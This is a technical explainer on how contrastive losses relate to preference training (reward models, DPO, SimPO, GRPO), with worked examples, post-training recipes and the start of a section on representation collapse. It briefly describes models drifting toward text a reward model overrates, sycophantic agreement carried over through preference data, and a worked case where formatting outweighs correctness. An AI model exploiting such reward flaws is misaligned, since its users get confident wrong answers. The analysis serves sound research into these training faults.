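# Representation collapse, shortcut features and spurious invariances: from contrastive learning to preference training

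## Contrastive learning and preference training: the basics

Contrastive learning trains a neural network by comparing examples. The network receives an example, a second that matches it and one or more that do not, and training adjusts its weights until the matching pair gets the highest score. Engineers use it mostly to build networks that represent images and short texts, for purposes such as search. Preference training is a stage in building a chatbot. Developers take a prompt with two answers, one of which a person or another model has judged better, and adjust a language model until the better answer outscores the worse one.

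Contrastive learning and preference training have nearly the same loss function, the formula whose value training reduces. Researchers who studied contrastive image and text networks repeatedly found three faults. The networks use few of the dimensions available to them, rely on easy cues that happen to separate the training pairs, and stop responding to differences that matter. Whether language models trained on preferences have the same faults depends on details of both procedures. We start with contrastive learning because it is older and an easier starting point.

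### Encoders, positives and negatives

The network in contrastive learning is usually an encoder, which turns an image or a text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called the input's representation. Researchers usually measure how close two representations are by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A good encoder gives two photographs of the same dog a high similarity, and gives a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a bridge a low one.

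A contrastive loss is any training objective that rewards scoring a positive example (one that matches a given input) above one or more negative examples (ones that do not). *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim et al., 2023) traces the loss to a 1993 paper and its formal definition to 2005 and 2006. Early work typically used class labels to decide which inputs matched. Later methods dropped the labels and created positives from the raw data.

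SimCLR, which Google researchers published in 2020, does this for images by augmentation. It makes two altered copies of every photograph, each with its own random crop, colour shift and blur, and treats them as a positive pair. The choice of alterations determines what the encoder should treat as irrelevant, here the framing and the tint. A small extra network, the projector, sits on top of the encoder, and the loss applies to the projector's output. Balestriero and colleagues report that the representation from before the projector works better for later tasks, so users discard the projector after training.

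CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, trains one encoder for images and one for text. Its positives are about 400 million images paired with their captions from the web. SimCSE, also from 2021, applies contrastive learning to sentences, which are hard to augment because changing a single word can reverse the meaning. Its unsupervised version passes the same sentence through the encoder twice. Dropout, a standard training technique that switches off a random fraction of the network's units on each pass, makes the two resulting vectors slightly different, and these vectors form the positive pair.

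Negatives take little extra work to collect, because everything else in a training batch can serve as a non-match. A SimCLR batch of $N$ photographs holds $2N$ altered copies, two of each photograph, so each copy has one positive and $2N-2$ negatives. In CLIP, each image has one right caption and $N-1$ wrong ones, and OpenAI trained with $N = 32{,}768$. Nobody checks these negatives, so two different photographs of spaniels count as a mismatch, as do two captions that say the same thing.

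### The InfoNCE loss

All three methods use versions of a loss called InfoNCE, which, according to Balestriero and colleagues, became central to the field after a 2018 method named contrastive predictive coding. It turns each training example into a multiple-choice question: given this input, which item in the set is its partner? For one input the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{\exp(s^{+}/\tau)}{\exp(s^{+}/\tau) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(s^{-}_{k}/\tau)}$$

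Here $s^{+}$ is the similarity between the input and its positive, $s^{-}_{k}$ the similarity between the input and the $k$-th negative, $K$ the number of negatives, and $\tau$ (tau) a positive number called the temperature. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right partner. The exponentials are all greater than zero, and dividing each by their sum makes the probabilities add up to one. The loss is minus the logarithm of the right partner's probability, so it approaches zero as that probability approaches one.

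In this example, one positive has similarity 0.8, two negatives have similarities 0.6 and 0.1, and the temperature is 0.1. Dividing the similarities by the temperature gives 8, 6 and 1. The exponentials are about 2,981, 403 and 2.7, which sum to 3,387. The probability of the positive is 2,981 / 3,387, or 0.880, and the loss is −log 0.880 = 0.128 (logarithms are natural throughout).

The temperature decides how sharply differences in similarity turn into differences in probability. It also decides which negatives matter, because the loss pushes each negative away with a force proportional to that negative's own probability. The same three similarities give quite different results as the temperature rises:

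| Temperature | Probability of the positive | Loss | Share of the push that lands on the closer negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.880 | 0.128 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.522 | 0.651 | 73% |
| 1.0 | 0.432 | 0.840 | 62% |

At a low temperature, training almost exclusively pushes the input away from its nearest negative examples, while at a high temperature it pushes the input away from all the negatives in the batch more evenly. Temperatures tend to be low in practice. SimCSE uses 0.05, and CLIP learns its temperature during training, starting from 0.07.

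### Preference pairs and reward models

Preference training replaces the batch of images with a preference pair: a prompt $x$ and two answers, one labelled chosen ($y_c$) and the other rejected ($y_r$). The label can come from a human annotator or, in most open datasets today, from another language model. It records only which answer won, not how much better it was or why.

To get from such verdicts to a score, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score $r$ and that the probability of one answer beating another depends on the two scores:

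$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{\exp(r(x,y_c))}{\exp(r(x,y_c)) + \exp(r(x,y_r))} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The difference inside the brackets is the margin, the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. Scores of 1.5 and 0.5 give a probability of 0.731. So do scores of 101.5 and 100.5, since only the margin enters.

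A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. In the usual construction, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out with code, a developer takes a language model and adds one linear layer. The layer reads the hidden state at the last token of the answer, that is, the vector the model has computed internally by that point, and maps it to a single number. In a language model, these hidden states are the representations. Training minimises

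$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

over the dataset, typically in a single pass to avoid overfitting. With a margin of 1 the loss is 0.313; with a margin of 0 it is log 2, or 0.693, the value for a coin toss.

In classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the expected score. Without a constraint, training drifts towards odd text that the reward model overrates. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty, $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model and a frozen copy called the reference model. The divergence measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ (beta) sets how heavily that movement is penalised.

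### Direct preference optimization

Training a separate reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is expensive, and Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, list instability among its drawbacks too. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut, now known as DPO. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model in training assigns to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the same under the reference model. The ratio of the two, $w_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, is the factor by which training has changed the answer's probability. For any reward function $r$, the penalised objective has a known best solution, and the ratio for that best model is

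$$w^{*}(y) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

In words, the best model multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless. But the equation can run backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log w^{*}(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

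The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Both answers in a preference pair share a prompt and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference of their rewards, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log w_\theta(y_c) - \beta \log w_\theta(y_r)\big)$$

Each of the two terms is an implicit reward, equal to $\beta$ times the log-ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions, that the substitution loses no generality. Reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt imply the same preferences and the same best model, and every such group of functions includes one that can be written as a log-ratio of this kind.

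Computing the loss for one pair takes four log-probabilities, each a sum over the tokens of an answer. Suppose the reference model assigns log-probabilities of −40 to the chosen answer and −45 to the rejected one, and the trained model assigns −38 and −48. The chosen answer's log-ratio is −38 − (−40) = 2, and the rejected answer's is −48 − (−45) = −3. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, and the margin is 0.5. The logistic function maps this margin to 0.622, which gives a loss of 0.474. Before the first update, the model being trained is identical to the reference model, so every pair starts with a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.693.

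An update moves the model's weights along the gradient, which raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The gradient's size depends on how wrong the current ordering is. This pair is weighted by $\sigma(-0.5)$ = 0.378, down from 0.5 at the start, and the weighting shrinks further as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate. With a larger $\beta$, a small shift in log-probability already produces a large margin, after which the pair has little effect on the update, so the model stays nearer to the reference.

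Summing over tokens gives long answers larger log-probabilities in absolute terms, and much of the later tinkering with DPO concerns length. Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in its answer. If the chosen answer above had 20 tokens and the rejected one 25, the log-ratios per token would be 0.1 and −0.12. Differences that small need a much larger $\beta$. With $\beta$ = 5 the margin is 1.1 and the loss 0.287. SimPO (simple preference optimization, 2024) averages over tokens in the same way but drops the reference model altogether and asks for a fixed minimum gap $\gamma$ (gamma):

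$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|} \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer.

### Where these losses sit in post-training

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. All later training is called post-training, and a common open recipe for it has three stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example answers token by token. The second is a preference stage, often DPO. The third is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model writes its own answers to problems that a program can check, such as a sum with a known result, and gets a reward only when the answer passes the check.

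Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, gave RLVR its name and released every part of their recipe, which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The preferences in their training data came from a language model's ratings, as they often do in practice. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool and collected an answer from each. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the best average became the chosen one, and a randomly picked lower-rated answer became the rejected one. In part of the data, one answer in each pair came from their own fine-tuned model. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 271,409 such pairs with length-normalised DPO.

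OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, keeps the same order of stages. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) also use length-normalised DPO, with $\beta$ set to 5, and describe preference tuning as "a stage of contrastive learning". For the reasoning version, OLMo 3 Think, they skipped the judge and took every chosen answer from the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 and every rejected one from the 0.6-billion version. The chat version, OLMo 3 Instruct, trains on a mixture of 260,000 pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks the mixture down into 125,000 pairs that set a stronger model's answer against a weaker model's, 125,000 that GPT-4.1 judged from a pool of 23 models, and 10,000 from multi-turn conversations.

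Both teams published average benchmark scores after each stage. The two projects used different benchmarks, so the numbers compare along a row only.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| OLMo 3 Think 7B (trial run) | 70.1 | 72.7 | 74.1 |

In Tülu 3, the preference stage produced nearly all of the gain over SFT, but the gains were uneven. The 8B model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, rose from 12.4 to 33.5 per cent and its score on the MATH benchmark rose from 31.5 to 42.0, while its safety average fell from 93.1 to 87.2. For OLMo 3, Ettinger and colleagues tried going straight from SFT to RLVR, which scored 71.9, compared with 74.1 with DPO in between. Each condition was run only once and the gap is only about two points, but the result suggests that reinforcement learning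 does not make the preference stage redundant.

It is less clear how common the preference stage remains. In early 2025, OLMo 2 followed the Tülu 3 recipe, including DPO (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). SmolLM3, a small open model that Hugging Face released later that year, also has a preference stage, and Lambert notes that its developers independently arrived at the same pairing of Qwen3 models as the OLMo 3 team. But Ettinger and colleagues write that most recent projects to build reasoning models left preference tuning out, and they name SmolLM3 as an exception. DeepSeek R1, whose recipe many of those projects copied in 2025, alternates fine-tuning and reinforcement learning and has no DPO step.

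The large open-weight models of 2026 have moved further in that direction. Lambert describes a recipe, first documented for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, in which developers train several specialist models with SFT and heavy reinforcement learning, then distil them into a single student by training it on its own outputs under the specialists' guidance. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5 all use some form of this recipe. His outline includes no DPO-type stage, though it could easily omit a short one within the training of a single specialist. The makers of ChatGPT and Claude do not publish their full recipes. Lambert nevertheless reports that leading models still use direct methods such as DPO extensively because they are simple, although several comparisons found that reinforcement learning gives slightly better quality. Experiments on DPO therefore apply most directly to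 open families such as OLMo and Tülu, whose preference pairs anyone can inspect.

A training pipeline without DPO may still use a pairwise loss to train its reward model. For example, the last stage of DeepSeek R1's training combines verifiable rewards with scores from preference reward models, and the standard way to train such models is still the Bradley-Terry loss on chosen and rejected answers.

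## In what sense a preference loss is contrastive

The case for a close link between contrastive learning and preference training has two premises: the losses have the same form, and the scores that minimise them estimate the same quantity. A mere resemblance between the losses would give people who train chatbots little reason to study the faults of image encoders. If both premises hold, a fault that follows from the form of the contrastive loss or from its minimum should also appear in preference training, but a fault with another cause, such as training from random weights, need not.

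### The same formula with different scores

InfoNCE with a single negative is the pairwise logistic loss. Dividing the top and bottom of its fraction by $\exp(s^{+}/\tau)$ gives

$$-\log \frac{\exp(s^{+}/\tau)}{\exp(s^{+}/\tau)+\exp(s^{-}/\tau)} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{s^{+}-s^{-}}{\tau}\right)$$

This is exactly the Bradley-Terry loss with $s/\tau$ in place of the reward. In the earlier example at a temperature of 0.1, using only the nearer negative gives a margin of 2 and a loss of 0.127, barely below the 0.128 with both negatives. DPO has $\beta \log w_\theta(y)$ where InfoNCE has $s/\tau$, so $\beta$ acts as an inverse temperature. Neither loss changes when both scores rise or fall by the same amount.

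Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, which caps the margin at $2/\tau$. But a log-ratio of probabilities has no upper bound, so DPO can widen a pair's margin indefinitely.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SemPA*, place both losses under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings. The model treats a ranking as a series of choices: first the best of all $N$ items, then the best of those left, and so on. The probability that item $y_1$ wins the opening choice is

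$$P(y_1 \text{ is best} \mid x) = \frac{\exp(s(x,y_1))}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s(x,y_j))}$$

Contrastive learning and DPO both use only the first choice in the ranking. In contrastive learning, the score is the similarity between two encoder vectors and $N$ can be in the thousands, whereas in DPO the score is the implicit reward and $N$ is 2.

*SemPA* also tests the link between preference and contrastive losses in practice. The training data were triples that SimCSE had used, each consisting of a sentence, a second sentence that follows from it and a third that contradicts it. Chen and colleagues asked LLaMA models to paraphrase the first sentence and ran DPO with the second as the chosen answer and the third as the rejected one. They then took sentence vectors from the hidden states and compared their similarities with human ratings. The average rank correlation over seven test sets (times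 100) rose from 70.0 to 77.7 for LLaMA 2 7B, and from 71.9 to 78.1 for LLaMA 3 8B. LLM2Vec, which trains LLaMA 2 with an explicit contrastive loss, scored 75.9. So a loss on answer probabilities can reorganise hidden states much as a loss on vectors does, at least when the pairs differ in meaning by design. However, the starting scores come from models with no extra training, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the contrast from that of practice at paraphrasing.

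An earlier paper, *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024), derived a preference loss directly from InfoNCE. The task is to pick out the ideal model's answer from $K$ answers to one prompt, where the others come from the pretrained model. The probability that each answer is the ideal model's is a softmax over the answers' rewards. The paper's loss, InfoNCA, trains the model's implicit rewards to match such a softmax. With two answers and a softmax sharp enough to give the better one all the probability, InfoNCA becomes DPO. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result differently, by treating rejected answers as samples for estimating the normalising constant of a probability model.

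### The mutual-information derivation and its weak step

A more ambitious derivation starts from mutual information, a measure of how much one random quantity reveals about another. Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, suppose that chosen answers come from one model, $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$, and rejected answers from another, $\pi_{\text{rejection}}$. Training should then raise the mutual information between the trained model and $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$ and lower it for $\pi_{\text{rejection}}$. Since nobody can compute these quantities directly, they use the Donsker-Varadhan bound, which holds for any scoring function $T$:

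$$I \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[T] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{unmatched}}\big[e^{T}\big]$$

Adding rejected answers to the second average loosens the bound but keeps it valid. Estimating the result from one chosen and one rejected answer then gives $\log \sigma(T_c - T_r)$, up to a constant. If $T$ is a reward model, maximising this expression is Bradley-Terry training.

Getting to DPO takes a $T$ built from the language model itself. Lv and colleagues pick the log-ratio of the trained model to $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$ for the chosen answer and to $\pi_{\text{rejection}}$ for the rejected one. The margin is then

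$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{chosen}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{rejection}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

DPO has the reference model in both denominators. The 2025 version goes from one to the other without an argument.

The ICLR 2026 submission of *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* defends the replacement in an appendix. It assumes that $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$ is the reference model reweighted by $e^{\alpha r}$, for some reward $r$ and positive number $\alpha$, and that $r$ is the implicit reward of the model in training. Under these assumptions, the log-ratio to $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$ equals $(1-\alpha\beta)$ times the log-ratio to the reference model, plus a constant.

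But the argument is circular. The chosen answers come from a fixed dataset, yet the assumption makes their distribution a blend of the reference model and the model being trained, so it changes with every update. If $\alpha\beta = 1$, the blend is the trained model itself and $T$ is zero for every answer. The appendix also gives $\pi_{\text{rejection}}$ the same form, so with the same $r$ and $\alpha$, the chosen and rejected models are identical and there is nothing to contrast. Flipping the sign of $\alpha$ for the rejected model would separate them, but the two log-ratios would then have unequal factors, $1-\alpha\beta$ and $1+\alpha\beta$, and the loss would not be DPO.

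Swapping in the reference model does limited damage to the argument. If the chosen and rejected models are fixed, as real data sources are, the swap changes each pair's margin by a constant. Every update still raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. But the swap changes how much each pair counts and where the gradient fades, and therefore the optimum. The derivation supports the claim that reward-model training is contrastive and that DPO pushes in the same direction. It doesn't establish that DPO maximises mutual information, although *The Secret Engine Behind RLHF*, an ICML 2026 poster with almost the same abstract, repeats that claim.

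### What the best score measures

A direct calculation gives a firmer link. Suppose that, for a given prompt, chosen answers come from a distribution $p_C$ and rejected answers independently from $p_R$. Take any two answers $a$ and $b$. A pair with $a$ chosen and $b$ rejected turns up with probability $p_C(a)\,p_R(b)$, and the reverse with probability $p_C(b)\,p_R(a)$. Among all pairs made of these two answers, the share in which $a$ is the chosen one is

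$$\frac{p_C(a)\,p_R(b)}{p_C(a)\,p_R(b)+p_C(b)\,p_R(a)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_C(a)}{p_R(a)}-\log\frac{p_C(b)}{p_R(b)}\right)$$

The reward model predicts $\sigma(r(a)-r(b))$ for the same share, and the logistic loss is lowest when the prediction equals the true share. One function achieves this for every pair at once:

$$r^{*}(x,y) = \log\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is any amount that depends on the prompt alone. The best reward for an answer therefore measures how much more often it occurs among chosen answers than among rejected ones. Quality enters only so far as it affects those frequencies.

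The same reasoning works for InfoNCE with any number of negatives. Its best score is the log of the ratio between how often an item appears as this input's positive and how often it appears as a negative. For CLIP, the ratio compares how often a caption accompanies this image with how often it appears overall. Statisticians call the general procedure density-ratio estimation, and *BSO* (2026) describes DPO as the version that uses logistic regression.

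For DPO the reward is $\beta$ times a log-ratio of probabilities. Setting that equal to $r^{*}$ and solving for the language model gives

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If nothing restricts the model, DPO shifts the reference model towards whatever distinguishes chosen from rejected answers, and a small $\beta$ makes the shift large. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO multiplies an answer's weight by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, if the answer is twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected.

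*Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula in reverse. It starts with a target model and chosen answers drawn from the reference model, then derives the distribution that the rejected answers should come from. On a small artificial problem where each answer is one of a fixed set of classes, DPO on data built this way converged on the target and came closer to it than SimPO and three other losses did.

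Independence is a restrictive assumption, but it fits datasets in which one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, as in the OLMo 3 Think data. The ratio is then the stronger model's probability divided by the weaker model's, so any habit in which the two models differ affects the reward, including a readiness to agree with the user. *Dr. SoW* (2024) uses this ratio directly as a reward to label preference data without human annotators.

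When a judge chooses between two answers, whether one wins depends on the other. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that also covers this case. At the DPO optimum, the relative probability of two answers equals their relative probability under the reference model multiplied by $o^{1/\beta}$, where $o$ is the odds that the label favours the first answer. So if a judge considers only correctness, bullet points earn no reward at the optimum, even if correct answers contain more of them. The density ratio therefore describes judged data well only to the extent that the judge responds to the features that distinguish winners from losers.

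The optimum also determines little about answers missing from the data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a DPO step doesn't change the probability of a good answer that the dataset doesn't cover. Real networks share weights across answers, so training does change those probabilities, but no comparison in the data controls whether they rise or fall.

### Bullet points against correctness

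Suppose a dataset fits the independent case and its answers have two features that matter, bullet points and correctness. Bullet points appear in 80 per cent of chosen answers and 30 per cent of rejected ones, while 70 per cent of chosen answers and 50 per cent of rejected ones are correct. The two features are independent within each group.

The best reward is then a sum with one weight per feature, and each weight is the log of an odds ratio:

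$$\log\frac{0.8/0.2}{0.3/0.7} = 2.23 \qquad\qquad \log\frac{0.7/0.3}{0.5/0.5} = 0.85$$

Format outweighs correctness by more than two and a half to one. The four kinds of answer score as follows.

| Answer | Share of chosen | Share of rejected | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets, correct | 56% | 15% | 1.32 |
| Bullets, wrong | 24% | 15% | 0.47 |
| Plain, correct | 14% | 35% | −0.92 |
| Plain, wrong | 6% | 35% | −1.76 |

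The reward model scores a wrong answer with bullets 1.39 higher than a correct one without them, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 80 per cent. This prediction matches the data, where the bulleted answer is chosen in four out of five comparisons between these two kinds of answer.

An unrestricted model still learns both format and correctness, because using one feature doesn't limit its use of the other. Suppose the reference model writes the four kinds of answer equally often. At $\beta = 1$, the DPO optimum uses bullets in 90 per cent of answers and is correct in 70 per cent. At $\beta = 0.5$ the figures are 99 and 84 per cent, and at $\beta = 0.1$ both exceed 99.9 per cent. The larger weight on format does harm where the model must trade one feature off against the other, or where training stops early.

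Early training also favours the bullets. If both weights start at zero, the first gradient step moves each in proportion to the gap between its feature's two frequencies, which is 50 points for bullets and 20 for correctness. The weight on bullets therefore grows 2.5 times as fast at first. This assumes that the network can detect correctness as easily as a bullet point, but correctness is usually harder to detect.

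### Four differences that could break the analogy

DPO and encoder training may still have different faults even where they share a formula and an optimum, because neither the formula nor the optimum describes how a network approaches that optimum or what it can represent on the way. DPO differs from encoder training in four ways that are relevant here. The table lists the expected effect of each difference on the three faults, before any experiment.

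| Feature of DPO | Use of few dimensions | Reliance on easy cues | Blindness to differences that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores probabilities, not vectors | Weaker | Stronger for wording | Weaker |
| One negative, not thousands | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger |
| Capable starting model, short training | Weaker | Unclear | Weaker |
| Frozen reference model | Weaker | Little change | Weaker |

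An encoder's loss acts directly on its vectors, so two inputs with the same vector get the same score. In DPO, hidden states affect the loss only through next-token probabilities. The model must still choose among many thousands of tokens at every step, so it can use many dimensions and fine distinctions. A separate reward model lacks this protection against collapse because it computes a single number from one hidden state, which requires only one direction in the space.

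A drawback of scoring answers with DPO's log-ratio is that the scores depend more on wording. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of scorer from the same six language models, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters, with the same preference data and loss. One put a linear layer on the hidden state, and the other used DPO's log-ratio. The log-ratio scorers did worse on the original test set, and also when the test answers were paraphrased or translated. On mathematics and code, which the training data didn't target, they did as well or better. Razin and colleagues' explanation is that a linear layer applies what it learns from one answer to others with similar hidden states. Raising the log-ratio of one answer may leave the log-ratio of a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it.

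They also tested a rival explanation, that a log-ratio scorer lags because it has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The model's log-ratios picked out the valid route in 99.3 per cent of test pairs, but it couldn't write a single valid route, so recognising good answers evidently doesn't require being able to write them.

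A preference loss compares the chosen answer with only one negative, whereas CLIP uses thousands. Picking the right caption out of CLIP's 32,768 conveys up to 15 bits of information, while picking the better of two answers conveys at most one. A crude cue can therefore reduce a preference loss much more. If the right caption and half of the wrong ones share some property, recognising it lowers CLIP's loss only from 10.4 to 9.7. In a preference pair, recognising a property that only the chosen answer has can take the loss almost to zero. A single negative also doesn't train the model to keep answers to different prompts apart, and it tests only the differences within that pair. This is partly offset by the rejected answer responding to the same prompt, which means the model can't rule it out by subject matter alone, as it could a random caption.

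Using few negatives also makes training noisy. Lv and colleagues compared two estimators of mutual information on artificial data with one negative each, and the gradients of the Donsker-Varadhan estimator varied far more than those of the other. It is less clear whether extra negatives would help in practice. Chen and colleagues tested InfoNCA with a 7-billion-parameter model and four rated answers per prompt. On MT-bench, a chat test marked out of ten, InfoNCA scored 7.63, ordinary DPO scored 7.34, and DPO on all six possible pairs of answers scored 7.38. InfoNCA also uses the size of the ratings, so most of its advantage may come from those rather than from the number of answers.

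The DPO stage of Tülu 3 8B started from a pretrained and fine-tuned model, whereas CLIP started from random weights and learned from about 1,500 times as many pairs. Such a short run has less opportunity to flatten the model's existing representations or erase distinctions it can already make. Starting from a trained model could make reliance on easy cues either more or less likely. The model already represents correctness to some degree, which an untrained encoder would have to learn, but it also represents length, tone and layout, and a small change in weights may be enough to make it favour them. This difference doesn't hold for every contrastive encoder, since SimCSE also starts from a pretrained language model.

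At the optimum, DPO reweights the reference model's probabilities and so preserves much of their structure. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that this restraint holds only at the optimum. The loss doesn't stop a model from drifting further before it gets there. The reference model also doesn't filter out bad cues. In the bullet-point example, the weights are 2.23 and 0.85 regardless of which responses the reference model makes more likely.

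A model trained with DPO can also keep preferring the wrong answer. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that DPO rewards improvement relative to the reference model, which may not be enough to put the answers in the correct order. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability 10 below that of the rejected one, the true difference in reward is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the optimum, the gap shrinks by 0.5/0.1 = 5. The trained model still assigns the rejected answer about 148 times the probability of the chosen one, although its implicit reward ranks the pair correctly. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only when the reference model is good enough. However, the penalised RLHF objective has the same optimum for this pair, so the example shows the influence of the reference model more than a defect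 specific to DPO.

### The reinforcement-learning step

All of this concerns DPO and reward models, which train on the pairwise loss. Reinforcement learning instead maximizes the expected reward of the model's own answers, whether that reward comes from a reward model or from a program that checks the answers.

A common algorithm for this is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), described in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers. Each answer's weight is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. This weight determines how strongly training pushes the answer's probability up or down. If two answers out of eight are correct, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, each correct answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

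That is a kind of comparison, and several papers call it contrastive. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves that, with right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's objective amounts to widening the average gap between correct and incorrect answers over all such pairs in the group. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) derives a similar form but identifies a difference from InfoNCE. All correct answers in a group receive the same weight, however well the model already separates them from the wrong ones, whereas the gradient of a logistic loss shrinks as the margin grows. *ReNCE* (2026) criticises an earlier attempt to put GRPO and DPO in one contrastive framework for resting on an abstract template for signed gradients.

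The source of the answers matters more for the three faults than the algebra of the loss. Under GRPO with a program as checker, the correct and incorrect answers both come from the current model. If the model uses bullet points equally often when it is right and when it is wrong, their frequencies cancel and training does not systematically favor adding more. Replacing the checker with a learned reward model removes this protection. A reward model with weights of 2.23 for bullets and 0.85 for correctness would reward the language model more for adding bullets to a wrong answer than for correcting it.

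## Dimensional collapse in image and text encoders

The image encoder in many SimCLR experiments represents each photograph as a vector of 2,048 numbers, but these vectors may vary along far fewer than 2,048 directions. This is called dimensional collapse. Theorists understand its causes well in simple networks, but it is harder to establish whether it does harm, partly because researchers use "collapse" for several conditions.

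### Collapse and its relatives

| Condition | What happens to the vectors |
|---|---|
| Complete collapse | Every input gets the same vector |
| Dimensional collapse | Vectors differ, but only along some of the available directions |
| Neural collapse | Members of a class get nearly the same vector, while classes stay apart |
| Anisotropy | Vectors crowd into a narrow cone around a shared direction |
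| Modality gap | Image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of one space |

Complete collapse makes an encoder useless because every input gets the same vector, but neural collapse often accompanies good classification. It appears when training continues long after a classifier stops making errors on its training data. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists the other usual conditions: classes of equal size, clean labels, and at most one more class than there are dimensions. The class averages then become equally long and equally far apart. Ten such averages span only nine dimensions, so a perfect ten-class classifier can look badly collapsed on any measure that only counts dimensions.

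Language models meet none of these conditions, because they choose the next token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands and rarely train for more than a few passes over the data. Wu and Papyan trained 230 small language models on simple children's stories and found that the models closer to neural collapse predicted held-out text better. The correlation persisted among models that differed only in their random seed. Their largest model had 205 million parameters, so the pattern may not hold for models as large as current chatbots.

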